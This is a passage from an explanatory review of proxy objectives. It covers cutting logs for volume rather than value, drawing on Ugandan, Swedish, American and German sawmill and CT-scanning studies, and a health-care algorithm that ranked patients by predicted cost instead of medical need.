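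Forghani, Carlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing value yield in wood industry through flexible sawing and product grading*, describe a program that searches for the most valuable way to cut up a scanned log, choosing from 80 types of board. The number of yes-or-no decisions it has to make grows steeply with the log's diameter. At the finest setting, the program took more than 100 seconds on the thickest of the study's 59 Swedish pine logs.

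They also found that a saw able to cut boards from anywhere in the log would earn 6.1 per cent more in total than cant sawing, but no current sawmill has one. The Ugandan figures are based on cant sawing, and the volume plans would achieve a smaller share if the mills had more flexible machines.

On the small logs at the circular mill, both plans recover 33 per cent of the volume, but the value plan earns 31 dollars and the volume plan 28. Some of these logs may have had two patterns with equal volume but different values. If so, the loss depends partly on how the program broke ties, which Ngobi and colleagues don't explain. A mill could avoid that part of the loss by choosing the more valuable pattern whenever two tie on volume.

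### Errors in the published figures

The paper contains several errors, and some of them affect its main results.

The averages for whole mills are wrong. Ngobi and colleagues weight the three classes by log volume, so each average must lie between the lowest and highest class figures. But under the volume plan, mobile band mill A averages 35 dollars, while its three classes earn 36, 41 and 54. Mobile band mill B averages 34, below its class figures of 35, 41 and 54, and the circular mill averages 26, below 28, 35 and 37. The circular mill's average under the value plan, 28, is also below all three of its class figures.

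Weights that added up to about 0.78 instead of 1 would explain all the faulty averages at the circular mill, including those for diameter and volume recovery. A mistake of that kind would cancel out in the share attained, but it doesn't fit all the averages at the mobile band mills.

The sample sizes don't agree either. Ngobi and colleagues used tests in which the degrees of freedom are one less than the number of logs. At the medium band mill, the degrees of freedom imply 257 logs, 159 of them large, but the stated sample is 106. They also imply 124 logs instead of 103 at the circular mill, and 98 instead of 100 at mobile band mill B. Only mobile band mill A matches, with 98.

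The two mobile band mills also have identical mean losses and standard deviations, to two decimal places, in all three classes. A copying error is much more likely than different logs producing the same figures by chance, so the two mills should count as one piece of evidence.

The results for small logs are inconsistent. At the medium band mill, the table of values shows no loss on small logs, but the table of tests shows a loss of 2.70 dollars, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Ngobi and colleagues report no significant difference in value for small logs at any mill. But at the circular mill the test statistic for 49 small logs is −6.9, which is highly significant, so the printed p-value of 0.06 must be wrong. For large logs at the same mill, the mean difference lies outside its own confidence interval, so it has the wrong sign.

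Ngobi and colleagues put the average gain from cutting for value at 8 per cent, but in their table average value recovery rises from 45 to 51 dollars, which is 13 per cent. Neither figure is reliable, because both depend on the faulty averages.

The loss on large logs at the medium band mill passes these checks. The mean, standard deviation and number of logs in that test are consistent, and the loss matches the table of values. Its confidence interval is 17 to 21 dollars, or 15 to 19 per cent of the attainable value. The loss at the mobile band mills is less certain. It is estimated from 14 large logs, and its confidence interval is 7 to 23 dollars, or 10 to 34 per cent.

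The exception at the circular mill also holds in part. Large logs lost least there in both tables, but the logs that lost most were small ones in the table of values and medium ones in the tests.

A better estimate of the averages weights each class by its number of logs, as implied by the tests, and by the square of its mean diameter. This assumes that logs in different classes were about equally long. The overall share attained is then about 86 per cent at the medium band mill, 91 per cent at both mobile band mills and 95 per cent at the circular mill.

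The mobile band mills come closest to having a good overall result that hides a poor one for some logs. At mill A, large logs hold about 31 per cent of the attainable value but account for about 71 per cent of the loss. At the medium band mill, by contrast, large logs hold about 80 per cent of the value. The overall result of 86 per cent is therefore close to the 83 per cent attained for large logs, and the problem would show in it.

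### Costs and real sawyers

The shares look worse after costs. Ngobi and colleagues assume 39 dollars per cubic metre for harvesting and milling, and nothing for the logs because the mills owned the plantations. For large logs at the medium band mill, cutting for volume then leaves a profit of 54 dollars and cutting for value leaves 73, so the share attained falls from 83 to 74 per cent. Under either plan, small logs lose money at the mobile band mills and logs of every size lose money at the circular mill, where deciding whether to saw the logs matters more than choosing a pattern.

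The volume plan is also a computed ideal, which a sawyer aiming for volume may not achieve. *Potential for improving sawing performance in low-technology environments*, another study of Ugandan plantation mills, compared the boards that sawyers actually produced with simulated results. The sawyers recovered 41 per cent of the volume, against 45 per cent in the simulation. They recovered 218,940 Ugandan shillings of value per cubic metre, against 330,135, or 66 per cent of the simulated value. Part of that difference in value may come from practical difficulties that a simulation ignores. Even so, it is larger than any loss from cutting for volume in the table above, which suggests that a mill working by eye could gain more from using computed patterns of either kind than from changing its objective.

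### Smaller gaps in earlier work

Ngobi and colleagues contrast their gain of 8 per cent with one of 3 per cent, which they attribute to Todoroki and Rönnqvist. The work they mean is *Combined primary and secondary log breakdown optimisation* (1999), which they cite in the text but leave out of their reference list. It describes a program that finds the best way to cut each slab of wood into boards and uses those results to decide how to cut the log into slabs. The user can choose to maximise volume or value. In simulations, the value rose significantly when the program took the quality of the boards into account. That gain came from avoiding knots, so even if 3 per cent is the right figure, it isn't comparable with the Ugandan losses, which came from the sizes of the boards.

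The other comparison is with a Swedish doctoral thesis, *Value Recovery and Production Control in the Forestry–Wood Chain using Simulation Technique* (Nordmark, 2005). Ngobi and colleagues cite it for the volume lost by cutting for value, which they give as 3 per cent in one place and 2.4 per cent in another. In the thesis, 2.4 per cent is the possible increase in a sawmill's contribution (income minus processing costs) from sorting its logs better, not a loss of volume.

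A different experiment in the thesis is more relevant. Nordmark also published it separately, as *Value recovery and production control in bucking, log sorting, and log breakdown* (2005). He simulated cutting 48 young Scots pine stems into logs and sawing the logs into boards. When the program had data only on the shape of the wood, it made choices that he describes as approaching those that would maximise volume. The boards were worth 8,496 kronor, and volume recovery was 44.0 per cent. When the program also had data on where the knots were, the boards were worth 9,088 kronor, and volume recovery was 45.3 per cent.

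The program without knot data therefore achieved 93.5 per cent of the higher value. But it also produced less volume, so it cannot have been choosing the plan with the most volume from the same options. Its estimates still included prices that depended on a board's length and on which part of the log it came from. The 6.5 per cent gap is mainly the benefit of better information and does not measure the value lost by cutting for volume.

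Nordmark found a strong correlation between value and volume across 28 simulations with different methods of measuring and cutting. A method that wastes less wood tends to do well on both. As with the 100 logs, this doesn't show that the pattern with the most volume is the most valuable one for a particular log. His results are also weak evidence about the effect of size in Uganda, because his stems were only 13 to 23 centimetres thick at breast height and his price list gave no premium for width.

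### Cutting stems into logs

Before a log reaches the saw, someone has to decide where to cut the felled stem into logs. This step is called *bucking*, and it limits the length and width of every board sawn from the logs.

Another simulation in Nordmark's thesis compared four ways of bucking the same pine stems: the original lengths, logs of 2.55 metres, logs of 4.95 metres, and a mixture of those two lengths. The best choice depended on the measure:

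| Measure | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Pieces sawn per hour | 2.55 metres |
| Value from the given supply of wood | 2.55 metres |
| Volume sawn per hour | Mixture of 2.55 and 4.95 metres |
| Contribution per hour | Original lengths |

Short logs gave the highest value partly because a board's worst section determines its grade, and a short board is less likely to contain a bad section. But short logs were not the most profitable choice once Nordmark accounted for the speed of the sawing line. Value per cubic metre of log, which served as the true objective in Uganda, is therefore also a proxy, and it may mislead a mill that has plenty of logs but little saw time. Ngobi and colleagues did not measure how many logs a mill could saw per hour under each plan, but they recommend measuring it.

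Nordmark also modelled a real sawmill that wanted boards of particular lengths. For boards with a small cross-section, the mill could raise the share of desired lengths only by losing a relatively large amount of volume. For larger boards, it could produce a significantly larger share without losing any volume. Maximising volume therefore conflicts with this mill's objective mainly in the small sizes, the opposite of the pattern at the Ugandan band mills. Whether large or small timber does badly under a volume plan depends on what buyers want.

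In the southern United States, loggers mostly deliver nearly whole stems, a system called *tree-length*. In the alternative, *cut-to-length*, a machine cuts each stem into logs of set lengths in the forest. *Applying an Optimum Bucking Method to Comparing the Volume and Value Recovery* (2024) compares the two systems for 57 pine stems, using the log specifications and prices of two regions. The method treats each possible log as a link between two cutting points on the stem. Working up from the base, it records the highest total value of the logs that could be cut below each point. It then traces back from the top to find the series of cuts that gives the highest value for the whole stem.

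Tree-length recovered more volume in both regions, but cut-to-length recovered more value. Stems up to 100 millimetres across at the stump had similar values under both systems, while larger stems had a similar or higher value per cubic metre under cut-to-length. The cut-to-length rules allowed pulpwood logs of only 3 or 6 metres, which left more wood over from small stems. This had little effect on value, and the total values for the two systems and regions differed by less than a dollar per cubic metre.

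This looks like the pattern at the Ugandan band mills, but the program maximised value under both systems, so the experiment compared two sets of rules for which logs are allowed. The comparison would show the cost of a proxy only for a landowner who chose between the systems by volume. That landowner would pick tree-length in both regions and lose less than a dollar per cubic metre overall. The sample also included three stems from each two-centimetre class of stump diameter, regardless of how common trees of that size were. In a forest with mostly small trees, the larger stems would count for less and the gap would probably be smaller.

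Machine operators lose more than that in practice. At three American sites, cut-to-length harvesters recovered 92.6, 89.7 and 93.8 per cent of the best value found by optimisation software (Conradie, 2003). The main causes of the loss were a tendency to cut fewer and longer logs than in the best plan, measurement errors, and logs that missed their specifications and had to be sold as cheaper products.

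### Volume and present value in a whole stand

Changing the objective can affect how a forest is managed much more than how a log is sawn. In *Optimizing any-aged management of mixed-species stands*, Haight and Monserud (1990) looked for the best way to manage mixed-conifer stands in the northern Rocky Mountains. They used a simulator of individual tree growth to optimise how much to plant and fell in each period. The trees in a stand could be the same age or different ages.

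For a range of stands, the long-run system that maximised present value was to keep trees of many ages and repeatedly fell selected ones. If a stand had too few trees, the owner sometimes had to start by felling everything and planting western white pine, a valuable and fast-growing species.

When they maximised the volume of saleable timber, two other systems tied for first place. One was a plantation of same-aged trees, and the other was a *shelterwood*, in which the older trees stay until enough seedlings have grown beneath them. Both relied on repeated thinning to grow the most vigorous trees to the largest sizes. The tie was a surprise because foresters widely believed that plantations produced the most timber.

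One reason the two objectives can conflict is that a cubic metre of timber adds the same amount to total volume whenever it is cut. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a cubic metre sold in 50 years is worth only 14 per cent as much as one sold today at the same price. Maximising volume therefore does not penalise a long wait or an early planting cost.

The study used 1987 prices, and its result for present value assumes that felling some trees doesn't damage those left standing. That assumption favours selective felling, in which loggers repeatedly work among growing trees. The best plans are also only the best the search found. Monserud and Haight, in *A Programmer's Guide to the Prognosis Optimization Model*, describe a program for this kind of problem that uses a coordinate search, which improves a plan by changing one decision at a time. Such a search can stop at a plan that no single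 change would improve, even if a very different plan would be better.

A forester also cannot calculate the loss separately for large and small trees, the way Ngobi and colleagues did for logs. Felling a large tree gives its neighbours more light and space, so the value of one tree depends on which others are felled. The bound on a subgroup's loss therefore fails in a stand, as it did for logs competing for saw time.

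## Logs with hidden knots: when value cannot be seen

In the Ugandan simulations, a board's value depended only on its size, so the program could find the most valuable pattern from a log's outside measurements. Many buyers also care about knots. A knot is the part of a branch that the growing trunk has enclosed. It starts at the pith, the core of the trunk. If the branch died early, many years of clear wood may cover the knot.

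The volume of boards a saw can recover from a log depends on the log's outer shape, the board sizes, the thickness of the saw cut and the position of the cuts, so a mill can calculate it without knowing anything about the inside of the log. The value of the boards also depends on their grades, which for hardwoods such as oak and beech depend mainly on the knots visible on their surfaces. Turning the log or shifting the cuts changes which boards contain the knots and how large the knots appear, even when the volume stays nearly the same.

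### Choosing the first cut by volume

*Best Opening Face* is a computer procedure for deciding where to make the first cut, which exposes the log's *opening face*. Steele, Wagner and colleagues (1993), in *Influence of Lumber Volume Maximization in Sawing Hardwood Sawlogs*, describe the search:

1. Place the first cut as far from the log's centre as possible while still getting a first board of the smallest acceptable size.
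2. Simulate sawing the whole log from that position and add up the volume of the boards.
3. Move the first cut a little closer to the centre and repeat the simulation.
4. Stop when the cut has moved by the thickness of one board plus one saw cut, and choose the position that gave the most volume.

Searching further would be pointless, because the cuts would then fall in the same places as before, with one board fewer.

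In this invented example, a log is a perfect cylinder 300 millimetres across, the boards are 25 millimetres thick and at least 100 millimetres wide, and each saw cut removes 4 millimetres. The face farther from the log's centre limits a board's width. If that face is y millimetres from the centre, it is 2√(150² − y²) millimetres wide. Because the boards all have the same length and thickness, their total width is proportional to their total volume.

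| Distance of first cut from centre | Boards | Total width |
|---|---|---|
| 141.4 mm (outermost position) | 9 | 2,131 mm |
| 135.0 mm | 9 | 2,155 mm |
| 128.5 mm | 9 | 2,164 mm |
| 120.0 mm | 9 | 2,150 mm |
| 112.4 mm | 8 | 2,031 mm |

The best position is 128.5 millimetres, where the two outermost faces are equally far from the centre. Steele (1987), in *Simplified procedure for computing best opening face position*, found that a centred pattern like this predicts the best opening face very well. The outermost position gives the most volume for only a small percentage of logs, so the first cut usually has to move inwards to maximise volume.

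Logs have the most knots near the centre, so Steele and colleagues expected the inward shift to make the saw cut through more knots and lower the boards' grade. In the example, the centred pattern yields only 1.5 per cent more volume than the outermost one. The outermost pattern would be worth more if it raised the average price of the boards by more than 1.5 per cent.

The argument is strongest when a sawyer turns the log and opens it on several sides, because the cuts on every side can then move inwards. In *live sawing*, the log isn't turned and all the cuts are parallel. Moving the whole pattern inwards from one side brings the cuts on that side closer to the centre but moves those on the far side further from it. Some boards may gain knots while others lose them, so the effect on total value depends on the log.

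Softwood mills adopted Best Opening Face quickly, but hardwood mills rarely used it. The procedure could have raised their volume by 6.3 per cent, only slightly less than in softwood. But prices differ more between grades in hardwood than in softwood, and the mills thought they would lose more money from lower grades than they would gain from the extra volume. Nobody had data to test this. Earlier studies had looked for the best way to turn a hardwood log, and the most recent found a 10 per cent gain in value. But they all opened the log at the outermost position, so they never calculated the plan with the most volume.

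### Red oak logs

The same researchers used digital descriptions of 24 red oak logs to test for a conflict between value and volume in *The Value Versus Volume Yield Problem for Live-Sawn Hardwood Sawlogs* (1993). *Methodology for locating defects within hardwood logs*, by Harless, Wagner and colleagues, explains how to locate defects inside a log and simulate sawing it. In their trial on a single log, the log's orientation and the sawing method both significantly affected the value of the boards.

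Steele and colleagues placed each red oak log in its most valuable orientation. They then simulated live sawing from five opening positions a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) apart and recorded the volume, grades and value of the boards. Choosing the position that gave the most volume rather than the most value cost about 2 dollars per log on average.

The conflict was statistically significant, but as with the Ugandan logs, this is not very informative because regret is never negative. The average loss is also hard to judge in dollars, because it would be 4 per cent of the value of a 50-dollar log but 10 per cent of the value of a 20-dollar one. The average could come from small losses on most logs or large losses on a few.

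The experiment probably understates the loss for a mill that can't see inside its logs, because the logs were already in the best orientation for value. A mill that chose both the orientation and the first cut by volume could lose more. Steele and colleagues concluded that a mill would need an internal scanner to get the most value, because it would have to know precisely where the defects were.

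### Beech logs in an X-ray scanner

X-ray computed tomography combines images of a log's cross-sections into a three-dimensional model that shows its knots. Stängle, Brüchert and colleagues (2014) used it to compare volume and value in *Potentially increased sawmill yield from hardwoods using X-ray computed tomography*. They scanned 57 beech logs from south-western Germany, kept the 33 whose scans were clear enough, and marked 670 knots in them by hand.

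A computer then simulated live sawing of each log at 12 angles, 15 degrees apart. It graded the boards by their knots alone and priced them at 130 to 390 euros per cubic metre. The values below are per cubic metre of log and include the chips and sawdust.

| Choice of angle | Volume recovered as boards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 angles | 29% | €93.40 |
| Angle with the most volume | 36% | €103.12 |
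| Angle with the most value | 34% | €110.44 |

A mill that turned each log to maximise volume would get 93.4 per cent of the highest possible value, an average regret of €7.32 per log. Maximising volume and maximising value led to different angles for 22 of the 33 logs, a disagreement rate of 67 per cent. The other 11 logs lost no value, so the average loss on those 22 was about €11, or roughly 10 per cent.

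Volume was still a useful guide. Picking angles at random would give an expected regret of €17.04, more than twice that of choosing them by volume. Turning a beech log can greatly change how much of it ends up as boards, and more boards usually bring in more money even if some have knots.

The most valuable angle can yield much less than the maximum volume. One crooked, low-grade log was worth 9 per cent more at an angle that gave only 82 per cent of its maximum volume. Checking the knots only to choose between angles with nearly equal volumes would have missed the best plan for that log.

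The true gap may be larger than it was in the simulation. The program trimmed the boards' edges to keep the most volume, even under the value plan. It also tried only 12 angles and never moved the first cut.

### More value from almost the same volume

In softwood, a mill may be able to gain value without giving up volume. *Profitability gain expectations for computed tomography of sawn logs* (Pernkopf, Riegler and Gronalt, 2019) summarises a 2014 simulation by Fredriksson that compared three ways of positioning a log. The first was the conventional *horns-down* position, which aligns the log's largest bend vertically. The second was the best position a program could find from the log's outer shape alone, and the third was the best it could find when it also had tomography data.

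The position chosen with tomography gave 13 per cent more value than the one chosen from outer shape, but only 0.5 per cent more volume. Compared with horns-down, it gave 21 per cent more value and 8 per cent more volume. Dividing these figures shows what each kind of information contributed:

| Change of position | Extra volume | Extra value |
|---|---|---|
| From horns-down to the best from outer shape | about 7.5% | about 7% |
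| From the best from outer shape to the best from tomography | 0.5% | 13% |

Knowing the outer shape raised volume and value by about the same proportion, so the average price of the boards hardly changed. Knowing the knots raised value almost entirely by improving the boards' grades. Two positions with nearly equal volumes can therefore differ greatly in value, as the two patterns did for the large logs in the invented yard.

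As in Nordmark's experiment with pine stems, the 13 per cent gap mainly measures the benefit of better information, rather than the cost of maximising volume. The position chosen from outer shape did not give the most volume available, since another position gave 0.5 per cent more.

Breinig, Berglund and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Knot Detection Errors When Using a Computed Tomography Log Scanner*, made a similar comparison for 57 Norway spruce logs, with 180 angles each. Their baseline was the angle that seemed most valuable when the program ignored knots and considered only wane, the rounded edge left where a board reaches the outside of the log. They then calculated the actual value of the boards from that angle. Choosing the angle with full knowledge of the knots raised the average value by 4 to 20 per cent, depending on the prices and the sawing pattern.

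A value calculated from a scan is also a proxy, because scanners measure knots imperfectly. Breinig and colleagues added errors to the knot data and found that errors in knot diameter did the most harm. When random errors had a standard deviation of 50 per cent of a knot's diameter, the scanner still improved the average result. But one log was worth 43 per cent less at the angle chosen with the faulty data than at the angle chosen from its outer shape.

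### The effect of grade prices

If every grade had the same price, knots wouldn't matter. They make cutting for volume costly only when the price difference between grades outweighs the extra volume.

Suppose one angle yields 0.100 cubic metres of boards, 40 per cent of them high-grade, and another yields 0.098 cubic metres, 70 per cent of them high-grade. Low-grade boards sell for 100 per cubic metre. (These figures are also invented.)

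| Price of high-grade boards | Value at the angle with more volume | Value at the other angle | Loss from choosing by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.00 | 9.80 | none |
| 107 | 10.28 | 10.28 | none |
| 120 | 10.80 | 11.17 | 3% |
| 150 | 12.00 | 13.23 | 9% |
| 200 | 14.00 | 16.66 | 16% |

Every row has the same log and volumes, so a mill that maximises volume could lose nothing one year and 16 per cent the next just because the market changed.

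In *The use of the first industrial X-ray CT scanner*, Rais, Ursella and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in simulations with 36 real Douglas-fir logs in southern Germany, using three sets of prices. Choosing the angle by tomography raised the average value by 4 per cent when prices differed little between grades, by 8 per cent when they differed moderately and by 20 per cent when they differed most. The median gain in the last case was 17 per cent, lower than the average because a minority of logs had large gains.

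Rais and colleagues compared the best angle with the conventional *horns-up* position, in which the plane of the log's greatest curvature is vertical, not with the angle that gave the most volume. But they kept the cutting pattern fixed, counted only the centre boards and graded them only by knots, so in their model the volume of boards should be the same at every angle. A mill choosing by volume would therefore have no reason to prefer one angle to another.

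Their simulation included errors in measuring the knots and in turning the log, so the gains it found are more realistic than if it had assumed a perfect machine. Rais and colleagues cite a simulation of Norway spruce in which the gain over horns-up fell from 11 to 6 per cent once the researchers allowed for inaccurate turning.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In *Computed tomography (CT) scanning of internal log attributes prior to sawing* (2019), a Canadian simulation, choosing the position with knowledge of the knots gave 23 per cent more value for jack pine and 15 per cent more for white spruce. The baseline was *sweep-up*, the traditional position, so these gains combine the benefits of knowing the shape and knowing the knots. In Fredriksson's simulation, the gain was 21 per cent over a conventional baseline but 13 per cent over one based on outer shape.

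Breinig and colleagues also found larger gains from tomography when the mill sawed floorboards of a single size than when it could choose from several widths and more lengths. They suggest that a mill with more sizes can correct a poor angle later, when it trims the boards.

### When an internal scan adds little

Rummukainen, Makkonen and Uusitalo (2021) report a result in *Economic value of optical and X-ray CT scanning in bucking* that seems to contradict these gains. They simulated 1,582 Scots pine stems, far more than in the experiments above. Harvesting machines usually use a two-dimensional profile of a stem's diameter to decide where to cut it into logs. An optical scan of the stem's full outer shape raised the value of the sawn timber by up to 5 per cent. But adding an internal scan before the stem was cut into logs brought little extra value for a mill that already used tomography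 to choose how to turn its logs.

The results differ because the scans inform different decisions. In the beech and spruce simulations, knowing the knots helped the mill decide how to turn a log. Rummukainen and colleagues asked how much a mill would gain from also knowing them earlier, when it chose the lengths of the logs. A mill that could scan each log later and turn it so that the knots did less harm had less to gain from the earlier scan. The small gain therefore comes from adding a second use of tomography, and a mill with no internal scanner could still gain much more from its first.

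The optical result also shows that some of the value lost in practice comes from poor knowledge of the stem's shape, which a mill can measure without X-rays.

### Recognising the logs that lose most

At most of the Ugandan mills, a tape measure was enough to pick out the logs that lost most from cutting for volume. Hidden knots make this much harder. Their position could define a subgroup, but a mill can't use it without a scanner. There was a similar problem in the chest X-ray study, where the data did not label the chest drains.

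A log's quality grade before sawing is one possible substitute. Stängle and colleagues graded the beech logs from images of the scans and calculated the average gain for each grade. None of the logs qualified for grade A, the highest.

| Grade | Logs | Gain of the value plan over the average angle | Gain over the angle with the most volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 13% | 7% |
| C | 15 | 17% | 5% |
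| D | 11 | 24% | 10% |

The gain over the average angle differed significantly between grades, so a mill could use the grade to decide which logs to turn most carefully. But the gain over the angle with the most volume, which is the value lost by using volume as the proxy, did not differ significantly between grades. Grade D logs lost the most, about 9 per cent of their attainable value.

The sample was too small to show that the grades lose equally. Stängle and colleagues report that the gain over the average angle had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in grade C and 9 in grade D. If the gain over the angle with the most volume varied as much, the 5-point difference between these grades would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a real difference of 5 points could easily go undetected.

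An optical scan shows how much a log's volume changes with the angle, but this is only a partial guide to how much its value changes. Most beech logs with large changes in volume also had large changes in value. However, at least two logs, one of grade B and one of grade C, varied greatly in value and little in volume. A mill that relied on their outer shape would have had little reason to turn them carefully.

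Size may still be a useful clue, but the beech experiment can't show whether it is, because Stängle and colleagues did not report the gap between the two plans by diameter. They also had to leave out some logs more than 45 centimetres thick at the larger end, because scans of logs that size were often unclear.

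## Health care: predicted cost in place of medical need

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to identify their sickest patients so they can offer them extra help. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined one of these algorithms in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, published in *Science* in 2019. To find the patients with the greatest medical need, the algorithm used the predicted cost of their care as a proxy. It served Black patients badly.

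### The programme and its cut-off

The extra help, called *high-risk care management*, gives patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. It is expensive, so places are limited.

The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and asked doctors to consider referring patients above the 55th percentile.

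The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so there were about 100,000 patient-years, 12 per cent of them for Black patients. The main measure of need was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or high blood pressure.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, patients' later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

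However, Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function.

To estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result, the researchers ran a simulation. They swapped a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until no such swaps remained. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

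This rise came from a simulation that used the patients' actual conditions, which no algorithm can predict perfectly, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the effect of training the algorithm on illness instead of cost. The simulation also gave no places to sick white patients below the cut-off, so ranking everyone by chronic conditions would probably give Black patients less than 46.5 per cent of the places. When the researchers trained a model on illness, 26.7 per cent of the patients it selected were Black.

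Black patients made up 12 per cent of the patients in the data and 17.7 per cent of those the algorithm identified for a place. Comparing these shares would not have exposed the problem, because the algorithm might have seemed to favour Black patients.

### Why an accurate prediction gives a biased ranking

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such algorithms, attributes this gap to discrimination and barriers to access, which make Black patients less likely to get the care they need.

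Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. (These figures are invented.) With a cut-off of $8,000, white patients qualify with four conditions, but Black patients need five. Predicting cost perfectly would not remove this difference, because the costs themselves differ.

The *Playbook* distinguishes this problem, *label choice bias*, from predicting the right target inaccurately. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through the skin, have the right target but are less accurate for Black patients. Checking accuracy for each group can expose this fault. The cost algorithm would pass that check, so someone has to state what it should predict and test it against that.

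Giving a cost model more information can even make its ranking by need worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a result that shows when this happens. Compare a simple model of the proxy with one that also uses some extra features. Let S be the additional variation in the proxy that the extra features explain. Let C be the average covariance between the richer model's prediction and the true outcome among people who are alike in the original features. The richer model's mean squared error on the true outcome is then higher than the simple model's by

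S − 2C.

S is never negative, so the extra features improve the prediction of the true outcome only if C is more than half of S. Past spending might not meet this condition. If two patients are equally ill but one spent more last year, that patient will probably cost more next year too, without being any sicker.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on synthetic data released with the 2019 study, which approximate the original records. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 features that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size and also selected more Black patients. A health system with no good measure of need to train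 on could therefore still improve its ranking by leaving some features out.

### Training on three different targets

The 2019 study also compared three models, one trained to predict total cost, one to predict avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers tested the models on patients held back from training. The table covers the 3 per cent of patients that each model ranked highest. The first three columns of figures give those patients' share of all the costs or conditions in the test data, and the last gives the proportion who were Black.

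| Model trained on | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model outperforms the other two on the target it was trained to predict. The total-cost model falls 13 per cent short of the best model on avoidable cost and 29 per cent short on chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model falls 27 per cent short on total cost and 15 per cent short on avoidable cost. The avoidable-cost model is a compromise, falling 14 per cent short on total cost and 12 per cent short on chronic conditions.

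The total-cost model therefore looks good overall only if we judge it by cost. Judged by chronic conditions, it achieves 71 per cent of the best model's result. The figure would be lower if we compared it with the best possible selection, because the best model's predictions are also imperfect. Still, the total-cost model is far better than chance. Picking 3 per cent of patients at random would find about 3 per cent of the conditions, so the total-cost model achieves about 64 per cent of the chronic-conditions model's improvement over random selection.

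The study directly shows that predicted cost serves Black patients badly. Measured by medical need, the overall result is also poor, and a health system that measured that result would have had reason to change the target without looking at race. The study therefore does not show a proxy that achieves nearly all of the true objective while failing one group, as volume did for the 100 logs.

### How one group's loss becomes another's gain

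The programme has a fixed number of places, so giving a place to one patient denies it to another. Of every 100 places, the total-cost model gives 14.1 to Black patients and 85.9 to white patients, while the chronic-conditions model gives 26.7 to Black patients and 73.3 to white patients. Choosing by cost therefore moves 12.6 places from Black patients to white patients, leaving Black patients with 47 per cent fewer places and white patients with 17 per cent more than under the chronic-conditions model.

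Because gains and losses offset each other in this way, a small overall loss would not have guaranteed a small loss for Black patients, as in the example of oak and pine logs competing for saw time. The comparison also doesn't give separate figures by race for the chronic conditions found, so we can measure each group's loss in places but not in medical need.

In the *Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues write that retrained algorithms "just work better, for everyone". The chronic-conditions model does find more illness with the same number of places, but it can't be better for every patient, because some white patients would lose their places. The case for retraining is that the patients who replace them are sicker on average.

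According to the 2019 study, the doctors who reviewed patients below the automatic cut-off corrected only a small part of the disparity, much less than a different training target would have.

### What later studies found in the released data

Modenesi and colleagues used the same synthetic records to examine where the original score mismeasures illness. They converted each score into an expected number of chronic conditions, then sorted the patients into five groups, which they call pockets, by the features that best predict illness. Race and sex were not among those features.

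Across all patients, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the actual 1.36. This agreement is only weak evidence that the score is accurate, because the researchers had fitted the conversion to the number of conditions in a separate part of the same data. Within the pockets, the score made large errors in both directions. It predicted 0.78 conditions too few in the sickest pocket, which held about a third of the records, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many in the other four. A second way of grouping the records picked out the 3 per cent with the most past conditions and kidney disease. For this group, the score predicted an average of 4.3 conditions, but the actual average was 7.7.

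The score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for white patients. Part of this gap arose because 49 per cent of Black patients' records were in the sickest pocket, compared with 33 per cent of white patients', and the score was too low there for both races. If the score had made the same average error for both races within each pocket, the difference in these shares would have produced a gap of about 0.2, by a rough estimate that treats the four healthier pockets as one. Most of the gap therefore arose because the score underestimated conditions more for Black patients than for white patients in the same pocket.

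Modenesi and colleagues also trained two new models that differed only in their target. The model trained to predict cost made errors in the same pockets as the original score. The model trained to predict chronic conditions had no detectable error or racial gap in any pocket, although a small racial gap of 0.13 remained overall.

A single proxy can cause errors for several groups at once. The cost-trained model also overestimated the number of chronic conditions by 0.73 more for women than for men, which a check on race alone would have missed. This gap appeared in all five pockets. The model trained on chronic conditions had no such gap.

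These results come from synthetic records, which no longer link a patient's data across years. The results support the original explanation but are not independent evidence from another hospital.

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tried to find the better target from a small sample of 1,024 patients, with equal numbers from each race. Their method estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group. If the amount differs between the Black and white patients a target labels high-risk, the target may be selecting different kinds of patient in each group.

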